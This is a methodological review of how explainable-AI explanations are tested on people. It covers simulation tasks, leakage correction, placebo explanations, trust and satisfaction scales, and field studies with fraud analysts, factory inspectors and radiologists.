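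With so many measures available, a researcher can run them all and publish only the flattering results. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several complementary measures, testing each with more than one reasonable setting, and including a random or naive baseline. Some researchers combine the results into one overall score, but there is no agreed way to do this. A simple average would be a bad choice because an explanation that named the same feature for every input could offset its lack of fidelity with perfect scores for stability and simplicity.

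## Testing explanations on people with simplified tasks

Researchers still use the three tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested for human-grounded evaluation, with some changes.

### The three tasks

In a *binary forced choice*, participants choose between two explanations, and researchers count how often they choose each. For the bank's refused applicant, one might be a chart showing −5 for income and −15 for missed payments, and the other a statement that she would have received the loan with only one missed payment. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe this as a test of face validity, or whether an explanation looks right. People may prefer a false explanation to a true one, so the task usually measures plausibility. Participants in *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019) chose between two plausible explanations of the same case. If only one of the two comes from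 the model, the choice has a right answer, and guessing would be correct half the time.

The score in *forward simulation* is the share of participants' predictions that match the model's output, even when that output is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim count intrusion tests as a version of this task because participants must tell the model's true output from a corrupted one.

In the original version of *counterfactual simulation*, the participant had to say what change to the input would change the output. Open answers are slow to collect, so Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, edited the inputs themselves and asked participants to predict the new output. For example, the bank's applicant might now have two missed payments instead of four. The formula gives her a score of 55, so the participant should predict another refusal.

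| Task | What the participant sees | What researchers score | Control condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary forced choice | Two explanations of one decision | Which one the participant picks | A decoy explanation, in random order |
| Forward simulation | New inputs, often after studying explained examples | Correct predictions of the model's output | The same inputs and examples without explanations |
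| Counterfactual simulation | An input, its output, an explanation and an edited input | Correct predictions for the edited input | The same material without the explanation |

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats counterfactual simulation as a test of both faithfulness and intelligibility. People can predict the model's behavior reliably only if the explanation is roughly true and they understand it. When they fail, the score doesn't show which of the two was missing.

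### The simulation gain and leaked answers

The control condition matters because people can often predict a model without help. Anyone would guess that a bank refuses applicants who miss payments. Researchers therefore calculate

simulation gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If participants predict 60% of the bank's decisions unaided and 75% with explanations, the gain is 15 points.

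The gain is misleading if the explanation gives away the output. An explanation consisting of the word "refused" would raise accuracy from 60% to 100% without showing why the bank refused. Real explanations can also give away the output, though less obviously. LIME's display normally includes the model's predicted probability, so a participant who sees it for the test case can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another. In their counterfactual test, participants saw an explanation for the original input and predicted the model's output for an edited version.

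Separating the examples is harder when a model justifies each answer in words. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for such cases. An observer first tries to predict the output from the explanation alone, without the input. If the observer succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and take the plain average:

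adjusted gain = ½ × (gain on leaking explanations + gain on non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and accuracy without explanations is 60% in both groups. With explanations, accuracy rises to 100% in the leaking group and falls to 40% in the other. The ordinary gain is 34 points, while the adjusted gain, which weights the two groups equally, is (40 − 20)/2 = 10 points.

Correcting for leakage can reverse a conclusion. One of their models judged how two sentences were logically related and explained its answers. With the explanations, the observer, a small language model called T5, predicted 93.7% of the model's outputs, but the adjusted gain was −15.8 points because the non-leaking explanations tended to mislead it. Three of the researchers also played the observer for 600 examples. They agreed moderately with T5 about which explanations leaked (a correlation of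 0.53) but less about which ones helped (0.29).

The adjustment has its own weaknesses. A handful of non-leaking explanations can determine half the score, and if every explanation leaks, there is no second group to average. It also helps to test a trivial explanation that only names the output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that this baseline beat every explanation method tested when the researchers hid the real names of the classes. Those observers were also language models, but researchers could also use the baseline with people.

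Researchers must also decide whether participants may decline to answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of a model that says a monkey would not outlive a human and cites the average human lifespan. Asked what the model would say about turtles outliving sharks, some people answered by comparing lifespans, while others thought the explanation didn't let them predict the answer. The researchers therefore let people mark a question as impossible to predict and calculated accuracy on the rest. Hase and Bansal required an answer every time, because an explanation that applies to very few cases could otherwise get an excellent score. Researchers who allow skipping should report the share of skipped questions alongside accuracy.

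### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation of the model differed. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients (a "clear" model) or didn't (a "black box").

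In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group had no model. If the model predicts *m*, the participant's guess at that prediction is *g* and their own estimate of the price is *e*, then

simulation error = |*m* − *g*|

deviation = |*m* − *e*|

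As expected, people who saw the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions with the least error. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the black-box eight-feature model followed theirs, although they would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

The last two apartments tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, produced the same pattern.

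In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw a model, and the harm from the clear model disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, so in the fourth experiment they tested this by warning half of the 800 participants about it. The clear model again made people worse at correcting the price when they had no warning, but there was no significant difference between the clear and black-box models among people who were warned.

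These experiments changed how researchers interpret simulation scores. A team that measured only simulation would have recommended the clear two-feature model and might have expected it to help people catch errors.

### Which explanation methods help

Hase and Bansal compared five ways of explaining neural networks, including LIME. Anchor finds a rule under which the prediction nearly always stays the same. A prototype method shows a similar known example, and a decision-boundary method shows step by step how to flip the prediction. The fifth method combines the other four. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned over $50,000. Thirty-two undergraduates took 39 tests and made 2,166 predictions.

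In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output for the same new cases again. The model was wrong on half of the test cases, so a student who just judged each review herself would score about 50%.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two rows split the responses by type of data, and the last two split the same responses by type of test.

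| Responses | Accuracy before | LIME | Anchor | Prototype | Decision boundary | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 | +1.7 | +3.7 | −1.9 | +3.8 |
| Income records | 70.7% | +11.3 | +5.0 | +1.7 | +5.3 | +0.3 |
| Forward tests | 69.7% | +5.7 | +0.9 | −2.6 | −0.9 | −2.1 |
| Counterfactual tests | 63.1% | +5.3 | +5.7 | +9.5 | +2.5 | +7.4 |

Only two changes were statistically significant, those from LIME on income records and from the prototype method in counterfactual tests. Both have wide margins of error, nearly nine points either way. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% level, one would look significant on average even if no explanation helped, so the two results are weak evidence for either method.

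An explanation may correctly identify what was enough for the original prediction and still not help with the next case. For a review that the model judged positive, Anchor gave "bittersweet" as the condition for the prediction. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", and Anchor's rule did not cover reviews without "bittersweet". No method improved on the students' earlier accuracy for this review.

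### Longer rules and new concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked which features of an explanation make it hard to use. They tested an idea from two members of the team, Doshi-Velez and Kim, that the number and form of "cognitive chunks" matter. They wrote sets of rules by hand that determined which food or medicine suited an alien in given circumstances. They chose aliens because nobody has prior knowledge of what aliens need.

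Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, to check one, or to judge whether a change in circumstances would affect a recommendation's correctness. Each new concept defined in the rules added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. Each extra line added only about one second, and repeating a condition in several lines had no clear effect. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people were 8 seconds faster in the food version and 13 seconds faster in the medical version when a recurring combination of conditions was written out in full rather than given its own name.

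These results show that formal measures of size can mislead. In a line count, a definition counts the same as any other line, but readers found definitions much harder. Accuracy hardly varied with the form of the rules, probably because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. Nobody could have answered without the rules, so the experiments compare explanations with each other and don't measure a simulation gain.

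### Explanations that are partly wrong

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much fidelity people need in an explanation. They showed 200 participants line charts that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each chart contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random place among similar-looking ups and downs, and a heatmap highlighted where to look. The heatmap didn't reveal the class, because participants still had to see whether the highlighted part was a peak or a valley.

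Each group saw heatmaps that overlapped the correct region to a different degree. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and 20 test predictions without it, then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the correct region | Mean test accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
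| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing gives 50%, so heatmaps that were 70% correct were nearly useless on average. Making them worse still had little further effect.

The averages don't show that some people learned the task and others didn't. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right. Someone who guesses does that well about 0.6% of the time, so nearly all of the 23 must have learned something. Many of the others scored near chance. Only 12 of the 23 named the right pattern, so the rest had either learned to use the heatmap without understanding the AI's rule or couldn't put the rule into words.

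Baer and colleagues shifted each heatmap to one side by a fixed amount. This control made the experiment possible but also limits it, because a real method may highlight a completely wrong region for some inputs and the right one for others.

### Explanations written by a language model

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used counterfactual simulation to test explanations that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave for its own answers. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes/no question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, with and without the explanation.

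Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth write that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for people, but the changes for seven types of follow-up question ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6. With 100 questions of each type, the overall gain is about 15 extra correct predictions, which doesn't justify the much larger rise in confidence.

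Some explanations also misled people. In one case, the model had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

They also ran the test with language models as observers. Explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for a stronger observer and 30 for a weaker one, far more than for people. On the questions people answered, a language model made the same yes/no prediction as the person only about 60% of the time. Gains measured with language models are therefore poor evidence of how much explanations help people.

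### Satisfaction, trust and perceived understanding

Many researchers ask people what they think of an explanation instead of setting them a task. Participants usually rate their agreement with statements such as "I understand how the AI works" on a five- or seven-point scale. A good questionnaire includes several statements about the same idea and averages the answers, because the wording of any one statement can distort the result.

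To validate a scale, researchers first ask experts whether its statements cover the idea being measured. They often summarize the experts' ratings of each statement with the *content validity ratio*, (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2), where *n* of *N* experts consider the statement essential. If eight of ten do, the ratio is 0.6. Researchers then check whether people answer related statements consistently, whether they give similar answers on another day, and whether the scores relate to other measures as expected.

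Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, report that Hoffman's team calculated content validity ratios for nine questions about satisfaction with explanations. Baer and colleagues describe the resulting Explanation Satisfaction Scale as widely used but not psychometrically validated. Both can be true, because content validity ratios summarise experts' judgement, which is only the first step in validating a scale.

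In Baer and colleagues' data, answers to five of the scale's statements correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with accuracy in the prediction task (0.24 at most). The statements seem to capture a general attitude to the explanation rather than the ability to predict the AI. In the group with the worst heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than chance.

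Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that students' ratings of explanations predicted whether the students would answer correctly. In the study of leaking explanations, online workers' ratings were most closely associated with whether an explanation gave away the answer. An explanation that states its conclusion is clearer to read, so people can rate it highly for giving away the answer, which simulation tests are designed to exclude.

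The name of a scale may also be misleading. Lage and colleagues reported "subjective satisfaction", but participants rated how easy the explanation was to use. These ratings closely followed response times, but faster workers also earned more per hour, which makes the match weaker evidence that the ratings are valid. The 167 participants in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) answered only one question about each of five qualities, so nobody can check whether their answers about any one quality are consistent. The question about accuracy asked whether the *model's* prediction was accurate, which participants could answer without considering the explanation.

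Trust scales measure an attitude too, and people may not act on it. In the first apartment experiment, participants reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the black-box eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point out of five, but they didn't follow it more closely. Researchers can measure reliance directly with *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

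Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5, because they moved halfway toward the prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference on this measure either. More trust or reliance is an improvement only when the model is right, so an experiment needs some cases where it is wrong.

### Placebo explanations and the illusion of understanding

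A *placebo explanation* looks like an explanation but has no useful content. Comparing it with a real one separates the effect of the content from the effect of receiving an explanation at all. The idea comes from a 1978 study by psychologist Ellen Langer's team, which found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience.

Later results with AI systems are mixed. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Eiband's team in which people had more trust in a system that recommended healthy choices when it gave reasons, even empty ones. They also cite Bingjie Liu, who found that empty explanations increased trust only when people thought they came from a human.

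Shymanski and colleagues asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for hypothetical people to claim Social Security, the US public pension. Each participant practised on ten scenarios, seeing the best age after each one, and then did ten test scenarios without help. A third received no explanations during practice. Another third received placebos, such as the bare statement that claiming at 70 would produce the most money for this person. The rest received "actionable" explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments.

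The average test error was 2.52 years with actionable explanations, 2.87 with none and 3.05 with placebos. The actionable explanations were significantly better than the placebos but not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.07). However, bonus payments, which fell by a quarter for each year of error and reached zero at four years, were higher with actionable explanations than with either alternative. The results are good evidence that the content of the explanations mattered, but the advantage over no explanation depends on how heavily one counts large errors.

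Participants were equally satisfied with the agent that gave placebos and the one that gave actionable explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. This rating alone would have given a team no reason to choose the better explanations. People who made smaller errors did rate the practice session and the helpfulness of the explanations more highly, but they had seen their errors and bonuses before they answered the survey, so they may have been rating their own success.

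People can also feel that they understand a system when they don't. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Chromik's team in which people, especially those without expertise, overestimated their understanding after reading explanations of individual decisions. They rated their understanding lower after taking a test. Researchers can measure this overestimation by asking for a rating before and after the test and recording how far it falls.

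### When ratings are the right measure

Ratings are better evidence when acceptance is itself the goal. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately with any version of their model than without one. They point out that if people are more willing to adopt a simple, transparent model, it could improve decisions overall even though it helps each user no more than a black box does.

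Suppose two displays of the same model each reduce a user's average error by $50,000, but 40% of people are willing to use the first and 70% the second. Averaged over everyone, the reduction is $20,000 for the first display and $35,000 for the second. An experiment that required everyone to use the model would not show this difference. Asking people whether they would use the model is a reasonable start, but giving them a real choice is better.

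This argument holds only if the model is good enough to deserve acceptance, because a pleasant explanation of a bad model could increase adoption and make decisions worse. Ratings are also the natural way to find out whether people experience an explanation as tiring, confusing or annoying. Shymanski and colleagues, who did not test experts in the task, add that experts' ratings may be more informative.

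### Participants, practice and sample size

An online sample is not a random sample of the public. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and excluded all but 367, mainly for failing practice questions. This removed many people who were rushing to get paid, and probably some who found the rules hard. Hase and Bansal required a course in computer science or statistics because some of their explanations used conditional probabilities. Their results may be too optimistic for people without that background.

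Tasks about aliens or abstract charts prevent participants from using what they already know, whereas a loan officer would use prior knowledge constantly. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations*, Boyd-Graber, Carton and colleagues (2022) encourage language researchers to move beyond simplified tasks, citing work by Buçinca's team on how poorly such tasks predict success in real use.

Participants also learn during an experiment. In the Social Security study, people who received no explanations made smaller errors in the test (2.87 years) than in practice (3.23 years), although the scenarios were different and may have been easier. Such learning is a problem for Hase and Bansal's design, in which students studied the examples twice and answered the same questions twice, with explanations only the second time. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but some of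 it could come from the extra study. A group that repeated everything without explanations would have shown how much.

Comparing separate groups avoids this problem, but learning can still interfere with the measurements. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each apartment's price just before showing them the model's prediction. People with the clear two-feature model soon gave first estimates close to predictions they hadn't seen yet, apparently because they had learned the coefficients from earlier apartments. The researchers therefore collected all the first estimates before introducing the model.

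Small samples make it hard to interpret a null result. Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points if scores varied as much as they expected. With perfect heatmaps, scores varied more than that. The 85% group scored 6.6 points lower than the 100% group, but the confidence interval ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. The experiment can't show whether a 15% loss of correctness matters, and real explanation methods could plausibly differ by that much.

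The number of responses may also make a study look larger than it is, because responses from the same person are not independent. Hase and Bansal's result for LIME on income records is based on 179 predictions, but their 39 tests covered ten combinations of method and data, or about four tests for each. Hase and Bansal allowed for the dependence between a student's predictions by resampling both students and questions when they calculated the margins of error, which is one reason the margins are so wide.

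Adding participants doesn't make up for having too few test cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had thousands of participants, but their evidence about whether people notice a model's mistakes comes from three unusual apartments, all with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This is strong evidence about how people react to that particular mistake, but researchers would need to test other kinds of error to find out whether clear models make those harder to notice too.

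## Testing explanations on professionals at work

Researchers who run an application-grounded evaluation, with professionals doing their real work, can still reach the wrong conclusion through small choices in the design.

### What a test needs

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) lists four requirements for experiments that test explanations. The experiment must use a task that people will perform with the deployed system, and measure success by what their organisation wants. The data must come from the same setting, because real records are messier than benchmark datasets. The participants must be people who do the job. The experiment must also isolate the effect of the explanation and include enough cases to detect it.

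To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment must include a condition in which participants see the model's output without one. Suppose loan officers judge 70% of applicants correctly on their own, 80% with the model's score, and 80% with the score and an explanation. Without the middle condition, researchers would attribute the gain to the explanation, although it came entirely from the score.

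In a well-known study by Lundberg's team, five anaesthesiologists used records of past operations to judge the risk of hypoxaemia, or low blood oxygen. They did better with a system that gave predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone, but Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the study had no condition with the predictions alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) found that 76 of 87 studies comparing people with and without AI reported positive outcomes. That is encouraging for medical AI, but such comparisons can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction it comes with.

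An explanation can also give the user extra predictions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 101 radiologists diagnosed cases with help from GPT-4. One group received a single diagnosis, another received the five most likely diagnoses in order, and a third received a diagnosis with the model's reasoning. A radiologist with the list might do better than one with a single diagnosis just because the list included the right answer. Comparing the first and third groups is a better test of explanation because both received only one diagnosis.

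Studies of professionals at work often compromise on how they measure success. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients without AI, with an AI-recommended dose, and with both a recommended dose and an explanation. One measure was how often a clinician changed the dose in the same direction as an expert panel and came within 20% of the panel's dose. This is much closer to clinical work than a quiz about the model, but it measures agreement with experts rather than the patient's blood sugar.

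### The first fraud study

Two experiments at the same online retailer show how much these choices matter. The retailer's model scores each order for fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. The system accepts orders that score below 500, about 82% of the total, and rejects those above 617, about 3%. Analysts review the orders in between, plus a few others that special rules pick out. They check details such as the addresses, the items, the device and the card's history.

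In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) recruited three professional analysts who already used the system. The analysts first judged 200 orders from the order details alone, then 200 with the model's score as well, and then 300 with each of three types of explanation. These came from LIME, TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees) and TreeInterpreter (another attribution method for such models). Every explanation listed the six most influential features, with those that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in green.

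The researchers chose the orders so that half were fraudulent, and they measured accuracy, the share of correct decisions.

| What analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |
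| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |

The score made analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations seemed to recover at least half of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it wasn't. With 200 or 300 orders in each condition, every accuracy figure has a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points.

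The sample's 50% fraud rate is a bigger problem, because the real rate among orders that reach the analysts is about 15%. With the score on screen, the analysts declined only about 22% of the sample's orders and did barely better than chance. People who expect the usual amount of fraud will approve too many orders in such a sample, whatever explanation they see.

### The second fraud study

Amarasinghe and colleagues, including several researchers from the first study, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, orders they had not seen, and the real 15% fraud rate. Each condition had 500 orders. Analysts could now escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers also added two kinds of placebo explanation. One listed random features from the model's data, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in the order's timestamp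 or the last two digits of the card number.

They replaced accuracy with *Percent Dollar Regret*, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

PDR = [(β + δλ) × D + α × F] / [(1 + λ) × L]

D is the total value of the legitimate orders that analysts declined, F is the value of the fraudulent orders they approved, and L is the value of all the legitimate orders. The other symbols are weights that the researchers estimated from sales records and conversations with the analysts:

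- **λ = 3** is the value of a customer's future purchases, as a multiple of the current order.
- **β = 0.5** is the chance of losing a sale after declining a legitimate order, since some customers pay with another card.
- **δ = 0.1** is the chance of losing that customer for good.
- **α = 3** is the cost of approving a fraud, as a multiple of the order. It covers the lost goods, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. (The published list of weights gives −3, but the formula needs a positive number.)

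A legitimate $100 order is therefore worth $400 to the retailer. Declining it costs (0.5 + 0.1 × 3) × $100 = $80, and approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300. Suppose an analyst approves one legitimate $100 order, declines another and approves a fraudulent $100 order. The regret is (0 + 80 + 300) / (400 + 400) = 380/800, or 47.5%.

If the analyst had caught the fraud and made only the other mistake, the regret would have been 80/800, or 10%. If the analyst had missed the fraud and approved both legitimate orders, the regret would have been 300/800, or 37.5%. Accuracy would have been two out of three in both cases.

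The researchers assumed that the senior colleague always decides correctly, so an escalated order adds no regret. It does add ten minutes to the decision time.

| What analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 2.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 3.2% |
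| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 1.6% |

None of the differences in regret was statistically significant. The score made analysts much faster. Adding TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter explanations made them significantly slower than the score alone and did not improve their decisions. The placebos led to about the same regret as the real explanations.

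Accuracy would have been a poor measure here. Analysts were most accurate with LIME but also had the highest regret with it, because they declined fewer legitimate orders and missed more fraud. Approving every order would be correct 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. If fraudulent and legitimate orders have the same average value, approving everything would also produce a regret of about 13%, higher than the analysts' regret in any condition.

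The ten-minute penalty for escalating an order explains much of the difference in speed. It adds about 35 seconds to the average with order details only (5.9% of orders at 600 seconds each) and 13 seconds with the score, so about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from fewer escalations. Without the penalty, analysts took about 38 seconds per order with the score, 42 with LIME, 48 with TreeSHAP and 49 with random features, so reading an explanation took time even when it contained nothing useful.

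### Confidence without better decisions

The analysts were more confident in their decisions when they had real explanations. They gave the highest confidence rating to 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were statistically significant. They also rated the available information as high quality more often, in 68% of cases with LIME compared with 54% with the score alone.

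Practice doesn't explain the rise in confidence, because the placebo conditions came last and confidence there fell back to about the level of the score alone. The analysts rated the information in those conditions as worse than having no explanation, although they still had the same order details and score. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but this didn't change how often they escalated or how good their decisions were.

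A team that chose an explanation method by these ratings would have picked LIME, the method with the highest regret. The ratings also differed between the two studies. In the first, the same analysts rated LIME below the other two methods for helping them decide quickly. Jesus and colleagues suggest that its explanations were too repetitive, because one feature appeared in 90% of them.

The three methods also gave quite different reasons. In the first study, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared on average less than a quarter of the features they listed for the same order, yet Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant difference between the decisions that followed. The analysts probably made little use of the explanations' content.

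### How much three analysts can show

Three people are too few to represent fraud analysts in general, although they were the retailer's whole team for this work. The researchers couldn't assign different people to different conditions, so they randomised the orders instead. A larger group might have shown, for example, that explanations help beginners more than experts.

All three analysts also went through the stages in the same sequence, starting with order details, then the score, then explanations. Some of the speed gained with the score may come from practice. The slowdown with explanations is more convincing, because practice should have made the analysts faster. However, at least some of them seem to have checked the explanations more carefully than they would at work. One analyst said it was much quicker to ignore explanations that made no sense.

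The lack of a difference in regret is weaker evidence than the slowdown. At a 15% fraud rate, 500 orders contain about 75 frauds, and analysts with the score missed about half of them. Regret therefore depends heavily on fewer than 40 orders, and a single expensive one can shift it. The researchers estimated that they had a nearly 70% chance of detecting the slowdown, but they give no such estimate for regret. The regret result depends less on the choice of weights. The researchers recalculated regret with many other values, including a cost for missed fraud of one to six times the order, and found no significant difference between conditions with any of them.

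No fixed formula captures everything the analysts aim for. They told the researchers that managers often change the goal, for instance by asking for faster reviews around Black Friday. They also said they get regular feedback at work, including examples of orders they got wrong. They got no feedback during the experiment, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was worth using.

Amarasinghe and colleagues present their results as a reversal of the first study. This is true of the model's score, which lowered accuracy from 62% to 51% in the first study and raised it from 77% to 82% in the second. Several parts of the design changed at once, so the cause of the reversal can't be identified, although the change in fraud rate is the most likely one. The two studies agree more about explanations than either team suggests, since neither found that explanations significantly improved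 decisions over the score alone.

### Factory workers and radiologists

The best evidence that explanations can help professionals comes from two experiments with images. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, in which 48 employees at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, with scores below 90 suggesting a defect. The researchers randomly assigned workers to see the score either alone or with a heatmap of the suspicious areas.

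In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. They too saw either a score alone or the same score with a heatmap, a comparison that Lundberg's team did not make.

The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty cases that people caught and the share of sound cases they accepted.

| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
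|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI judgements followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI judgements overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points for the workers (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and 4.7 points for the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). They had no significant effect on speed in either experiment. With heatmaps, a typical factory worker found 26 of the 28 defective boards instead of 23.

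The radiologists with heatmaps found the same share of lesions as those without, but the balanced accuracy figures imply that they raised fewer false alarms, on about 23% of healthy X-rays instead of 32%. That could spare some patients an unnecessary scan, though Senoner and colleagues consider a missed lesion the more serious error.

Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to help people both follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Heatmaps helped the factory workers do both. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed more of the AI's correct judgements but overruled fewer of its mistakes. The AI's accuracy implies that it made only five mistakes on the test images in each experiment, so the evidence about overruling comes from five circuit boards and five X-rays, regardless of how many people looked at them.

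Neither experiment tested people without AI, but both allow a comparison with the AI alone. Its balanced accuracy was 95.6% on the circuit boards and 82.2% on the X-rays. In both experiments, people who saw only the AI's score did worse than the AI alone, and people who also saw heatmaps did slightly better than it.

Both tests were more artificial than daily work. Faults or lesions appeared in 14% of the images, which is more than these professionals usually see. The radiologists also worked through an online survey and only had to answer yes or no.

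### Why heatmaps helped when fraud explanations didn't

The heatmap may have helped mainly by showing people where to look. Senoner and colleagues argue that it adds no information to the AI's assessment, because the score is the same with or without it. But a worker can use the heatmap to see which of a board's many components to check, which isn't clear from a score of 40 alone.

When the factory task was repeated with online workers who had no inspection experience, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the professionals. If people needed expert knowledge to judge the AI's reasoning, the professionals should have gained much more. Testing a placebo heatmap, or a plain box around the suspected defect, would help show what the heatmap contributes beyond a location. Whether it contributes anything more might not matter to Siemens, which wants the defects found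 either way, but it matters to anyone who concludes that people decide better when they understand an AI's reasoning.

A worker can also check a heatmap directly by looking at the highlighted spot to see whether a component is missing. But a fraud analyst who learns that the billing address raised the risk score still can't tell whether the customer is a thief or has just moved house.

The quality of the AI's advice differed too. The inspection AI was nearly always right, so workers benefited from any display that persuaded them to follow it. The fraud analysts mostly saw orders that the model couldn't clearly classify as fraudulent or legitimate, with scores in the narrow range from 500 to 617. An explanation of such a score describes a prediction that is itself of little use. Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that this may make fraud review a poor setting for feature attributions.

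These differences are plausible explanations, but no experiment has varied them separately. The two projects also differ in the type of data, the number of participants and the measure of success.

### Other trials with clinicians

Most of the other clinical comparisons found smaller effects. In an earlier trial by Jabbour's team, cited by Senoner and colleagues, explanations improved accuracy in diagnosing hospital patients by only 1.5 points. Senoner and colleagues suggest the gain was small because participants also saw deliberately biased AI, which may have reduced their trust.

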